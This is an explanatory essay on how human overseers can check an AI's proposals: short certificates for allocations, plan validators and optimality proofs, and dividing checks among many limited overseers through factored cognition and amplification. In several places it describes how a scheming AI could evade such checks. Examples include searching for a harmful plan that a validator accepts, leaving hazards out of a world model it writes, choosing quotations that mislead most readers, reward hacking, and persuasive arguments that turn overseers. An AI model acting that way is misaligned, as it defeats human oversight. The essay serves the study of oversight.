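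The coordinator doesn't have to prove that the result is good, and people see only their own part of it. If an AI took the coordinator's place, a population could carry out the AI's plan after reading 1,000 bits and still have no evidence that the plan was good. Cummings and colleagues also assume that everyone follows the message faithfully.

### Checking reports against a count

An AI that relies on people's reports also needs some protection against false ones. *Market tallies* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know how much they care about quality. In this model, a very short public announcement is enough to expose a single liar, however large the market is.

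Suppose goods come in three qualities, numbered 0 to 2, and buyers in four types, numbered 0 to 3. A registry that knows everyone's true number adds up these numbers, divides the total by 4 and announces the remainder. Sellers and buyers then report their numbers, and trade goes ahead only if the reports produce the same remainder. If the true total is 12, the registry announces 0. A seller with a good of quality 0 who claims quality 2 raises the reported total to 14, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the market cancels all trade.

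The registry needs four possible announcements, or two bits. This is enough even for a market of 1,000 sellers and 1,000 buyers, which can have about 84 trillion different compositions. In general, the minimum number of announcements is the larger of K, the number of qualities, and L, the number of buyer types. Fewer cannot work, because a single seller could report any of K qualities and the check must distinguish all of them. The same is true of a single buyer and L types.

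Vaccari's count measures what the registry makes public, but the registry itself may need detailed records on everyone. He stresses that the announced number must come from a source outside the reports. If an AI collected the reports and calculated the remainder from them, it would always match them. An overseer would need an audit, a public register or some other source that the AI doesn't control.

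The check has other weaknesses. Two people's lies can cancel out, for example if one seller reports a number that is 1 too high and another reports a number that is 1 too low. One person's honest mistake stops trade for everyone. Even when all the reports are true, several buyers may approach the same seller while another seller gets none. To prevent this, Vaccari adds certified capacities, posted prices and a rule for assigning buyers when too many want the same thing.

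### What honest answers cost

Payments are a more common way to keep people honest, and they sometimes require no extra communication. In the one-bit auction for two clinics, A pays 1/3 whenever it wins. B pays 2/3 if it wins after A says yes, and nothing if it wins after A says no. Neither clinic can gain from a false answer, and the planner needs no more information to set the payments.

In other cases, the payments take far more communication than the decision itself. Dobzinski and Ron (2021), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, construct an example with two participants, Alice and Bob. Alice has a private number, and Bob has a private table that assigns an outcome to each number she might have. Larger numbers never lead to outcomes worth less to her. To find the outcome, Alice sends her number in k + 1 bits, and Bob looks it up and announces the outcome in another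 k + 1 bits.

To make honesty worthwhile, Alice's payment must depend on what she would have received for every smaller number she could have reported, and therefore on a large part of Bob's table. Dobzinski and Ron choose the possible tables so that each one leads to a different payment, and there are so many tables that stating the payment takes at least 2^k bits. When k is 20, Alice and Bob need 42 bits to find the outcome and more than a million to find the payment. Fadel and Segal had already proved that the gap is never more than exponential, so this example is about as bad as possible.

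Dobzinski and Ron admit that the example is not very natural, though they build an auction for identical items that has the same problem. Many practical cases are easier. If each person either wins or loses, as when people compete for a single machine, the communication needed to compute payments grows no faster than the number of people times the square of the communication needed to find the outcome.

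The planner can also use randomness to estimate Alice's payment. It randomly picks one number smaller than the one she reported, finds out what she would have received had she reported that number, and uses the answer to estimate what she should pay. The payment is then correct on average, which is enough if Alice cares only about her average gain. An overseer may therefore find it much harder to check an AI's claim that its payment scheme makes people honest than to check its allocation, especially if the scheme must work without randomness.

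### Agreeing on the aims

The problems so far have had an aim fixed in advance, usually the highest total value or the most matches. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) examines how much communication people and AIs need to agree on many aims at once. It builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge.

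Nayebi's model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks, such as scoring an AI's behaviour for helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusals and privacy. Each task has up to D possible states of the world, and each state has a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different partial knowledge about which state is true. They broadcast the score they expect and update their beliefs after each message. They agree when, for every task and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

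Under Nayebi's general lower bound, for some tasks and starting beliefs, any protocol needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as M · N² · log(1/ε), where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of agents and ε is the tolerance. With five tasks, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 5 × 100 × 6.64, or about 3,300 bits, up to an unknown constant. That is about 400 characters of text, which is easy to send. The bound becomes a serious obstacle when M or N is very large; with a million tasks, a thousand agents and the same tolerance, the formula gives more than six trillion bits. Nayebi concludes that nobody can encode all human values in an AI and that people should first agree on a short list of them.

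Each task in this model has one scoring function that applies to everyone, so the agents disagree only about which state is true. To represent two people who want different things, the model has to treat their dispute as uncertainty about a shared fact. Agreement in this sense is also symmetrical, since it may come about because the AI has learned what people want or because people have adopted the AI's view.

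### Do the pairs add up?

The factor N² comes from counting pairs of agents, but the proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), doesn't justify it. The proof uses a score that is a sum of numbers the agents hold privately. It shows that any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits to agree and multiplies this by the number of pairs, without ruling out that one message could serve several pairs at once.

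Agents can approximately agree on a sum after sending one message each. Suppose ten agents each hold a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and want their estimates of the total to differ by at most 0.01. Each agent broadcasts its number to within 0.005, which takes seven bits because there are 100 possible rounded values. Each agent then estimates the total by adding its own exact number to the others' rounded numbers. Any two estimates differ only by the rounding errors in those two agents' numbers, which together come to at most 0.01.

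| | 10 agents, 5 tasks | 100 agents, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the bounds for all pairs | 1,495 bits | About 164,000 bits |
| Broadcasting seven bits per agent and task | 350 bits | 3,500 bits |

The broadcast uses fewer bits than the supposed minimum, and the number of bits grows with N instead of N². The agents don't need to broadcast, either. Nine of them could each send their seven bits privately to the tenth, who adds up the rounded numbers and sends each of them the total in ten bits. That takes 765 bits for the five tasks.

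The example also breaks the model's requirement that scores lie between 0 and 1, since a sum of several numbers can exceed 1. Dividing the sum by N fixes this but also shrinks the disagreement. With a hundred agents and a tolerance of 0.01, any two of them would agree before exchanging any messages, because each private number can change the average by at most 0.01.

The N² bound could still be true. It only requires that some task needs that many bits, and a task in which each agent holds much more private information might. But adding up the pairs does not prove the bound. The factor M is easier to defend, because when the private numbers for different tasks are unrelated, hearing about one task reveals nothing about the others.

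The N² factor returns if we count each bit once for every agent who reads it. In the broadcast, each of the ten agents reads nine seven-bit messages per task, for a total of 3,150 bits across all agents and the five tasks. This may be the more relevant measure for overseers with little time to read. A trusted program that adds up the numbers would reduce the reading to ten bits per person per task.

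### How long agreement could take

Nayebi also gives upper bounds, which show that agreement is possible. Fully rational agents need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The first term is for the exchange that gives them a common starting point, and the second is for the conversation that follows. The messages can be as coarse as "high", "medium" or "low" without changing the bound.

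For ten agents, five tasks, a thousand states, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first part is 500,000 messages and the second is five quadrillion. Nayebi calls the upper and lower bounds closely matched, but only for a restricted class of protocols and only up to polynomial terms such as the second part. In this example, those terms raise the number of messages from feasible to infeasible.

The agents in this result have unlimited computing power, update their beliefs perfectly and report their expectations honestly. Each also knows what kinds of information the others can have. Nayebi then considers agents with limited computing power, who can only evaluate the score of a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs. The second ability is demanding because it requires a person to simulate what an AI believes, and an AI to simulate what a person believes.

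For these agents, the upper bound is exponential in D. Even two agents who share their starting beliefs, have a single task and accept a tolerance of one half would need up to about 10^(10^13) steps, far more than there are atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one particular protocol, which has to make the agents' conversation look almost like one between perfect reasoners. It doesn't show that a simpler protocol would need nearly as many steps.

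Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols that rely on this kind of sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, they may need on the order of a million samples to notice. Nayebi takes this to mean that some reward hacking, where an AI exploits gaps in how people score it, is inevitable when there are many possible states. He recommends concentrating oversight on cases where a mistake would be dangerous. An overseer who can choose which cases to examine doesn't have to wait for a rare one to turn up at random, but needs some idea of where to look.

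## Checking a plan: steps, goals and claims that nothing better exists

Unlike an allocation, which is a single decision, a plan is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the next one starts. Researchers in automated planning have written programs that search for plans since the 1960s, along with other programs that check them. They wanted to catch bugs in their planners, but their checks work the same way whoever wrote the plan, even if it was an AI trying to mislead an overseer.

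In the simplest formalism, called STRIPS, a state is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it starts, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. It may also have a cost. A sequence of actions solves the problem if every action's preconditions are true when it starts and all the goal facts are true at the end.

### Following a plan from state to state

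Suppose a van and a machine are at a depot, and the goal is to get the machine to a clinic. The AI proposes three steps.

| Step | Must be true before | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Van at depot, machine at depot | Machine at depot | Machine in van |
| Drive | Van at depot | Van at depot | Van at clinic |
| Unload | Van at clinic, machine in van | Machine in van | Machine at clinic |

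The checker starts with the two initial facts, looks up the preconditions of the first step, updates the list of facts and moves on to the next step. It needs five look-ups for the preconditions and one for the goal. If the AI had put the drive first, the van would already be at the clinic when it was time to load, so the checker would reject the plan at the second step.

Checking a 50-step plan with four preconditions per step takes 200 look-ups, plus one for each goal fact. If there are ten possible actions at every step, there are 10^50 candidate plans, but the AI can name its choice in 167 bits. At ten seconds per look-up, a person could check the plan in a little over half an hour. A program called a validator normally does this, and researchers have proved some validators correct, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal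 Planning Problems*.

Longer plans take more work to validate, and a problem that can be stated briefly may need a very long plan. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts represent the digits of a binary number, and the only available action adds one to it. Getting from all zeros to all ones takes about a billion steps, which would take a person 34 years to check at one step a second.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. A program can decide whether a plan exists without writing the plan down. It tries every possible halfway state, checks whether one plan leads from the start to that state and another from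 there to the goal, and splits each half in the same way. For the billion-step plan, it has to keep only about 30 halfway states in memory at a time, though the search may take extremely long.

Plans get this long only when actions can make true facts false. If none can, each useful step makes at least one new fact true, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. Checking such a plan is quick, though finding one can still be hard.

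### Claims about all the other plans

Validation confirms that a plan reaches the goal. An AI may also claim that no plan is shorter, or that the goal is impossible, which are claims about every other sequence of actions. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) collects many of the results on how hard such claims are to check. The table combines them with Bylander's result for problems that list every action explicitly.

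| What the AI claims | Worst-case difficulty of checking |
|---|---|
| This plan reaches the goal | In P |
| This plan is the shortest | coNP-complete |
| This plan is within a stated margin of the shortest | coNP-complete |
| No plan reaches the goal | PSPACE-complete |
| This plan follows a required hierarchy of tasks | NP-complete |

The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short certificate. If a 50-step plan isn't the shortest, anyone who finds a plan of 49 steps or fewer can prove that a shorter one exists with at most 196 look-ups, again assuming four preconditions per step. If the plan is the shortest, no known kind of proof is always short. Accepting a nearly shortest plan doesn't make the worst case easier, whereas accepting an allocation with a lower total value sometimes made the certificate far shorter.

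An AI might also claim that its plan works whatever the circumstances. This is easy to check in STRIPS if only a few facts are uncertain at the start. The checker marks those facts as unknown and rejects the plan if any step relies on one that no earlier step has settled. This check fails when an action's effects depend on the circumstances, such as pressing a switch that turns a light on if it was off and off if it was on. With 20 uncertain facts there are 1,048,576 possible starting states, and trying the 50-step plan from each takes about 210 million look-ups. If the plan's actions also depend on what people find along the way, 20 yes-or-no observations can give it more than a million branches, making it too long to read.

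### Following an approved procedure

Sometimes an overseer cares about how a plan reaches the goal. For example, a hospital may require all deliveries to follow its procedure. Planners describe such requirements with a hierarchical task network (HTN), which breaks large tasks into smaller ones until only actions are left. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving a building, which the agent can do by the stairs or the elevator.

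To check that a plan follows the hierarchy, the checker has to find a way to break the tasks down into exactly this sequence of actions. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this check is NP-complete even for very simple problems, and even when the actions are known to be executable in the given order.

Lin and colleagues show that checking a plan against a procedure stays NP-complete even when there are no tasks left to break down. Suppose the procedure lists 20 separate loading tasks and requires some to come before others. If the plan simply says "load" 20 times, the checker must work out which loading step corresponds to which task. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to match them, and only a few may satisfy all the ordering rules.

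The AI can remove this difficulty by labelling each step with the task it carries out. Twenty labels take 100 bits, and the checker then only has to confirm that the labelled steps are in a permitted order. When the tasks still have to be broken down, the AI can add a record of how it broke them down. An overseer who wants plans to follow a procedure should ask for this record along with the plan.

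Checking is also easy without labels if the procedure fixes the order of all steps. The problem then resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar, which takes polynomial time. Checking is harder if the procedure consists of templates with blanks, such as "move item X to room Y". Lin and colleagues prove that it is then at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### Proving that nothing is cheaper

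Suppose 20 lights are off and each has its own switch. The AI presses all 20 switches and claims that no plan with fewer presses turns on every light. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) uses this problem to show how badly a certificate can go wrong.

One way to certify that no shorter plan exists is to lower the budget to 19 presses and prove that the problem then has no solution. A common search method finds the original plan after examining 20 states, but to prove that 19 presses are not enough, it has to examine 1,048,555 states, nearly every combination of lights with at least one still off. The step that rewrites the problem with a lower budget is also unverified, so the certificate would not expose a bug there.

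A person can see straight away that 20 lights need 20 presses. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, designed certificates that can express this kind of reasoning, because they are built from inequalities. For the lights, a single inequality is enough:

lights still off + amount spent ≥ 20

The checker has to confirm three things.

- The inequality is true at the start, when 20 lights are off and nothing has been spent.
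- No action can make it false. Pressing a switch reduces the first number by 1 and increases the second by 1.
- If the goal has been reached, the inequality implies a cost of at least 20. No lights are off, so the amount spent must be 20 or more.

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. The certificates of Dold and colleagues include a formal proof of each of the three points, and a program can check these proofs in time polynomial in their length. A separate validator confirms that the AI's plan works and costs 20. Together, the two checks prove that the plan is the cheapest.

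An AI can build the invariant from a record of its search, so it doesn't need to find an elegant inequality. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for A*, a widely used method that explores states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the first plan that A* completes has the lowest possible cost. The record has an entry for every state the search explored and a proof that each estimate it relied on was not too high.

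Writing the record slows the search by at most a constant factor if the proofs about the estimates are quick to write. But the certificate may be about as long as the search. Each entry has one term for every fact in the problem and one for the cost, so a search that explores a million states with 30 facts each produces 31 million terms. No overseer could read this, but a program can check it, and the overseer has to trust only that program. Mugdan and colleagues tested a different kind of certificate on several planners. Every certificate passed, and checking was computationally demanding but feasible.

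The main competition for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems has required certificates since 2013, and the competition for programs that verify hardware designs introduced them in 2024, according to *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026). A hardware certificate shows that a circuit can never reach an unsafe state, whatever inputs it receives. Helmert and Schindler show that the planning certificates of Dold and colleagues are a special case of hardware certificates, so an invariant can also cover a huge number of contingencies without listing them.

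### Proving that no plan exists

An AI might say that the overseer's goal is impossible, perhaps to persuade them to accept a different one. An invariant can prove that the goal is impossible if it is true at the start, no action can make it false, and it is false in every state that meets the goal. But if short certificates of this kind existed for every impossible goal, NP would equal PSPACE, which most specialists consider very unlikely.

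Wang and Abdulaziz tested how well certificates work in practice on 397 planning problems in which actions take time and may overlap. Each run was limited to half an hour and 48 gigabytes of memory. Their system, which accepts only results that pass a verified checker, proved that 75 problems have no solution. It ran out of time on 176, ran out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on the other 11. The best of the unverified programs they compared it with proved 146 unsolvable.

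In one group of nine problems, someone in a dark cellar has to mend broken fuses by the light of matches. The problems are impossible because there are more than twice as many fuses as matches. The system proved only three of them impossible, and none of the other programs did better, because none used this counting argument. An AI that noticed the argument could offer it as a certificate, which a checker that can handle simple arithmetic could confirm quickly. As with item prices, a particular problem may have a short certificate even if the worst case doesn't, so a more capable AI might save the overseer a great deal of checking.

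The overseer still has to trust several things besides the certificate. Wang and Abdulaziz list the program that reads the problem, the program that turns general action templates into specific actions, the proof assistant that checked their mathematics, the software that turned the verified definitions into a working program, and the hardware. The overseer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs. AI models wrote more than 99 per cent of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to problems with numbers, but the proof assistant checked every step.

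### What the model leaves out

All of these checks compare a plan with a model of the world, which is a written list of facts and actions. A validator cannot detect a harmful side effect that the model doesn't include.

Suppose gas is leaking into the cellar with the broken fuses. In the model, lighting a match only provides light for a while and uses up the match. The AI's plan is to light a match and mend the fuse. Every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end, so the validator accepts the plan, even though it would cause an explosion. A certificate that no other plan is faster would not alert the overseer to the danger either.

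If the overseer adds the fact "there is gas in the cellar" and makes the absence of gas a precondition for lighting a match, the same validator will reject the plan at the first step. This requires somebody to think of gas first. Asking somebody who has recently been in the cellar might help, but reading the plan more carefully would not, because the plan contains no hint of gas.

In Bylander's basic model, an action changes only the facts on its own list, so it has no indirect side effects. He also studied a richer model with general rules, from which a program can work out further effects. These rules can leave the result of an action ambiguous. For example, if a rule requires at least one of three doors to be open at all times, and an action closes the only open one, the rule doesn't determine which of the others opens. Bylander settles such cases by ranking the facts in advance, but somebody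 has to choose the ranking and write the rules.

A model that omits an available action can make a possible goal look impossible, just as one that omits a hazard can make a bad plan look safe. The proof that there are too few matches is correct in a model where matches are the only source of light, but the overseer may have a torch in the car. Both kinds of omission are more worrying if the AI wrote the model, because it may leave out whatever would count against its proposal.

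### Is checking easier than finding?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether people could check the plans of an AI much more capable than themselves. In his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said they could not. He argued that people only partly understand the real world, where a plan has its effects, so they can't tell by inspecting the plan whether the results will be good. He added that the most valuable plans would rely on things the AI had worked out and people had not. He thought that if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the AI that made it would have to be weaker than they are in that domain.

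This argument fits plans whose effects depend on facts or mechanisms missing from the overseer's model, such as plans to release a new organism or reorganise an economy. It is much less convincing for a timetable or a delivery route. No person could search through 10^50 sequences of actions, but the best one may rely only on facts the overseer already knows. An AI can therefore be far better than people at finding such plans and still produce plans that people can follow step by step.

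In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, also from 2022, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to drawing general lessons from complexity theory. People often say that checking is easier than finding because they are thinking of problems in NP. Those problems are easy to check by definition, so they give little reason to expect the same of anything outside NP.

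The planning results support him. Claims that a plan is the shortest or that no plan exists are not known to have short proofs, even when every fact is in the model. The loading tasks are an even clearer case, because finding a valid sequence is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a sequence that obeys the ordering rules by repeatedly choosing a task whose predecessors are finished, but checking somebody else's unlabelled sequence is NP-complete. Labels make checking easy, but the overseer has to ask for them, and some claims have no labels that would help.

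Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, it doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking a result is much easier than finding it in almost every field.

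His argument fits plans that people can test cheaply, such as a new battery design that a laboratory can build and measure. Much of the checking in research consists of such tests, which can expose side effects that nobody had modeled. The argument is weaker for plans that people can carry out only once, or whose harm would appear years later, because the overseer then has to decide from the description alone.

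Engineers are also usually checking the work of colleagues who want the design to succeed. Suppose one valid plan in a million does serious harm through an effect missing from the model. An overseer will almost never receive such a plan by chance. But an AI that preferred the harmful result could search through millions of valid plans until it found one, and the validator would accept it.

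## Dividing one check among many limited overseers

A validator can check a plan of any length, but some proposals need human judgement on every line. If no one person has time to check them all, an overseer can split the work among many people who each see a small part. Copies of an AI can fill in when there aren't enough people. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this approach factored cognition. Its *Progress update* (2018) describes the aim as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers "who don't know the big picture".

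### Adding up the long budget

Suppose each overseer of the 4,096-line budget can add only eight numbers.

| Level | Overseers | What each one reads | What each one returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Eight quotations | A subtotal for 8 lines |
| 2 | 64 | Eight subtotals | A subtotal for 64 lines |
| 3 | 8 | Eight subtotals | A subtotal for 512 lines |
| 4 | 1 | Eight subtotals | The verdict |

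This tree needs 512 + 64 + 8 + 1 = 585 overseers. Together they read 4,680 numbers, 14 per cent more than the budget contains. At ten seconds a number, that takes 13 hours of work, compared with a little over 11 for one person reading every line. But no overseer works for longer than 80 seconds, and if everyone is available at once, they reach a verdict in less than five and a half minutes.

Dividing the check therefore saves each overseer time but slightly increases total human effort. The total falls only if an AI takes over most of the positions in the tree.

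### Humans consulting humans

Paul Christiano proposed an idealised version of such a tree called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question and can put subquestions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect, each subquestion goes to a copy of the person, who can consult further copies.

Christiano suggested HCH as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after a great deal of careful thought. Nobody could build it, because if each copy asks eight subquestions, even a tree with ten levels contains more than 150 million copies.

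*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, a way to approximate the tree by training a model. A person answers a question with help from several copies of the current model, and the model then learns to give the same answer without help.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person asks one copy of the model which design is more useful, another which costs more, and a third what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then combines the answers, which requires value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these judgements along with the facts.

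In the budget example, the model's answers are useless at first, so the person can answer only questions they can settle alone, such as the total of eight lines. Once the model has learned to give these totals, the person can find the total of 64 lines by asking it for eight subtotals, and the model then learns to give 64-line totals too. Two more rounds extend this to all 4,096 lines. Each round adds one level to the tree, and the model learns to do the work of all the levels below, so nobody has to assemble 585 overseers.

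To save more of the person's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the replies. This model then produces most of the training examples.

They tested the method on five puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must output an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. The program queries the model for the item's position after half the shuffles, then for where an item starting there ends up after the same number again. A planner can use the same kind of halving to examine a billion-step plan.

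The models solved all five puzzles and were at worst modestly slower than models trained directly on correct answers. They needed about twice as much computation per question but only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles, which a program could easily divide, don't show whether people can divide realistic tasks.

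Training keeps the answers but not the tree, so the finished model may reach a total in a different way. This can make it faster, but it leaves the overseer no record of subtotals to inspect. The overseer can still ask the model for the eight subtotals behind a total and check whether they add up. This would expose a model whose answers contradict each other, but not one whose false answers are consistent.

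### Using helpers to judge

An overseer can also use AI helpers to judge another AI's proposal. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) build their method around a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to score an AI's work during training. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an AI on a job they can rate unaided. That AI then helps them rate the work of a more capable one, which can help them rate the next.

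Leike and colleagues describe an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book to rate it would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For the budget, people could train a helper to compare a single quotation with market prices, then use the helper's findings to rate an AI that drafts whole budgets. The rater receives the work and the helpers' findings and returns a score.

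The method assumes that rating work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this may not be true of yes-or-no questions, where deciding whether "yes" is right can take as much work as answering. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to produce.

The ratings also have to cover every aspect of the work, because the AI may handle anything the raters ignore in unwanted ways. If they check each machine's price and delivery date but not its running costs, the AI may learn to choose cheap machines that are very expensive to run. Leike and colleagues propose that one AI list the aspects to check while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next AI or whether training could reduce them.

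### When one overseer in a hundred makes a mistake

Suppose each of the 585 overseers independently has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, and any mistake spoils the total. The chance that nobody makes one is 0.99^585, or about 0.3 per cent. On average there will be nearly six mistakes.

Repeating the work helps a lot if the overseers compare results at every position in the tree. Running the whole tree three times and taking the majority total is useless, because almost every run will contain a mistake.

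| Arrangement | Overseers | Chance that a correct total wins |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer at each position | 585 | 0.3% |
| Three separate trees, then a vote on the total | 1,755 | About 0.002% |
| Three overseers at each position, with a vote | 1,755 | 84% |
| Two at each position, and a third if they disagree | About 1,182 | 84% |
| Five at each position, with a vote | 2,925 | 99.4% |

Calling in a third overseer only when the first two disagree is as reliable as having three from the start, and it needs about a third fewer people. With two overseers at each position, only about a dozen of the 585 pairs will disagree.

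Cross-checks can take even less computation. One puzzle that Christiano and colleagues used is to find the shortest route between two points on a network. The program queries the model for the first stop on the route, then looks up whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the program marks the question as unresolved instead of passing on a wrong answer. The look-up takes almost no computation, but it can't detect a stop that is next to the starting point but on the wrong route.

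Votes work best when there is only one right answer. Three people who add the same eight numbers correctly will agree. But if they each suggest a site for a new clinic, they may give three different good answers, and a vote wouldn't distinguish those from a bad one. Christiano has suggested that the overseers discuss their answers and then say which ones they approve of. This takes more of their time, and they have to be able to recognise a good answer they didn't think of.

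The figures in the table also depend on readers making mistakes independently. Suppose a supplier gives prices in thousands but mentions this only in small print. Most readers will make the same mistake, and adding more readers won't help. If 60 per cent of people get a question wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 65 per cent of the time. An AI trying to get the budget passed could look for quotations that mislead people in this way.

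A tree of overseers can also miss an error even when each of them checks their own part correctly. Suppose lines 12 and 3,900 both rely on the same grant, which can't cover both. Each line and subtotal is correct by itself, but no first-level overseer sees both lines, and the overseers above see only subtotals. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar danger in using AI systems for safety research. Even if each finding is correct, combining them wrongly could produce an overconfident conclusion that a new AI is safe.

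### How much each overseer may see

William Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer in Christiano's proposals. One, the high-bandwidth overseer, has between 15 minutes and a day with an input and can read as much of it as time allows. In 15 minutes a person could read 90 lines of the budget, so 46 people could read all the lines and a 47th could add up their subtotals.

A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small fixed set, whether the input is the original question or an answer from another overseer. The overseer can pass a document to others without looking at it, for example by asking for the total of "list A" without opening the list.

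The limit is so severe for security reasons. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Voting among copies of the overseer is no defence, because the same argument would persuade every copy. An overseer who has been persuaded could also pass the argument on to the others. Christiano hoped that questions could be too short and simple to contain an attack.

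He felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10^8 possible questions contains no attack, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10^30. He didn't know at what number in between attacks would start to appear. Picking one question out of 10^8 takes about 27 bits, and picking one out of 10^30 takes about 100. A question of just two words from a 10,000-word vocabulary already takes the full 27 bits.

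Christiano based the smaller figure on what a team could test. A person who invents a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people inventing questions at random. A team could therefore run a search equivalent to testing 100 million random questions, but not 10^30.

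The scheme works only if complicated questions break down into simpler ones. Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely an imaginary person is to produce it when inventing questions at random. Half the time, this person picks a random question and then one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. "When did this happen?" comes up in answering many questions, so it is more likely to be produced than most of them and counts as simpler.

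If answering a question involves 16 subquestions, each is simpler than the original under one definition of complexity as long as nobody has more than a 1/32 chance of guessing the original from it. Each subquestion must therefore leave out about five bits of the original. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

But a group of safe overseers isn't necessarily safe. Christiano imagined one overseer asking what the user wants and another asking which action would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they lead the group to pursue a rough description of the user's wishes as if it were complete. Whoever divides up the task has to notice such problems, and Christiano thought this would require a better theory than anyone had.

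### Replacing the overseer with a table

If an overseer can receive only a small number of different inputs, somebody could write down the response to each one in advance and replace the overseer with the resulting table. Saunders concluded that if no collection of such tables could do a task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do it either.

A look-up table is enough to add up the budget. To add two numbers by hand, a person looks at one digit from each and a carry of 0 or 1, so the table needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Adding 4,096 amounts takes 4,095 additions, or at most 32,760 look-ups if the numbers have up to eight digits. At ten seconds an entry, a person could check the whole table in 33 minutes, and nothing written in the budget could then corrupt the arithmetic.

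Deciding whether a quotation is reasonable is much harder to reduce to tables. The price alone may use up the 27 bits, leaving none to describe the item or the supplier. Low-bandwidth overseers would have to split the judgement into tiny questions about the price of similar items, the supplier's record and so on. An experienced buyer might sense that something is wrong without being able to say what.

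### Knowledge that people cannot take apart

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem with the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one by reading it. They may be able to use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences, so they can't explain it to a group whose members each see two words.

Christiano accepted the objection but still proposed dividing up such tasks. The translations would get worse, and with enough division the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped the group could still learn to use outside information, including advice from human translators, and so use data to regain the particular skills it had lost. Whether a group of such limited overseers can become arbitrarily capable is an open question.

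Christiano was more optimistic about images. He had played three rounds of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in which two players try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One player might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees at the edge of one. If the players still disagree about a single pixel, the judge looks at that pixel. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, which suggested to him that amplification could classify images too. Like debate, the game follows only one branch of the tree, whereas amplification would have to work back up from the pixels to the cat.

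Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and pictures may be an unusually favourable case. The pixels contain everything the players disagree about, and most people can describe details such as a cat's ears. The meaning of a French sentence, however, depends on thousands of other sentences that the judge hasn't read. The experienced buyer's knowledge is more like the translator's because it comes from years of seeing other quotations. An overseer could give the group a database of past prices, but it would help only with what someone had thought to record.

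Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He wrote that Christiano's replies to individual difficulties partly answered them but seemed to make others worse, and that he could see no single set of choices with which the whole scheme would work. For example, giving each overseer more to read (higher bandwidth) makes it easier to use their experience but also leaves more room for an attack.

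### Trials with people

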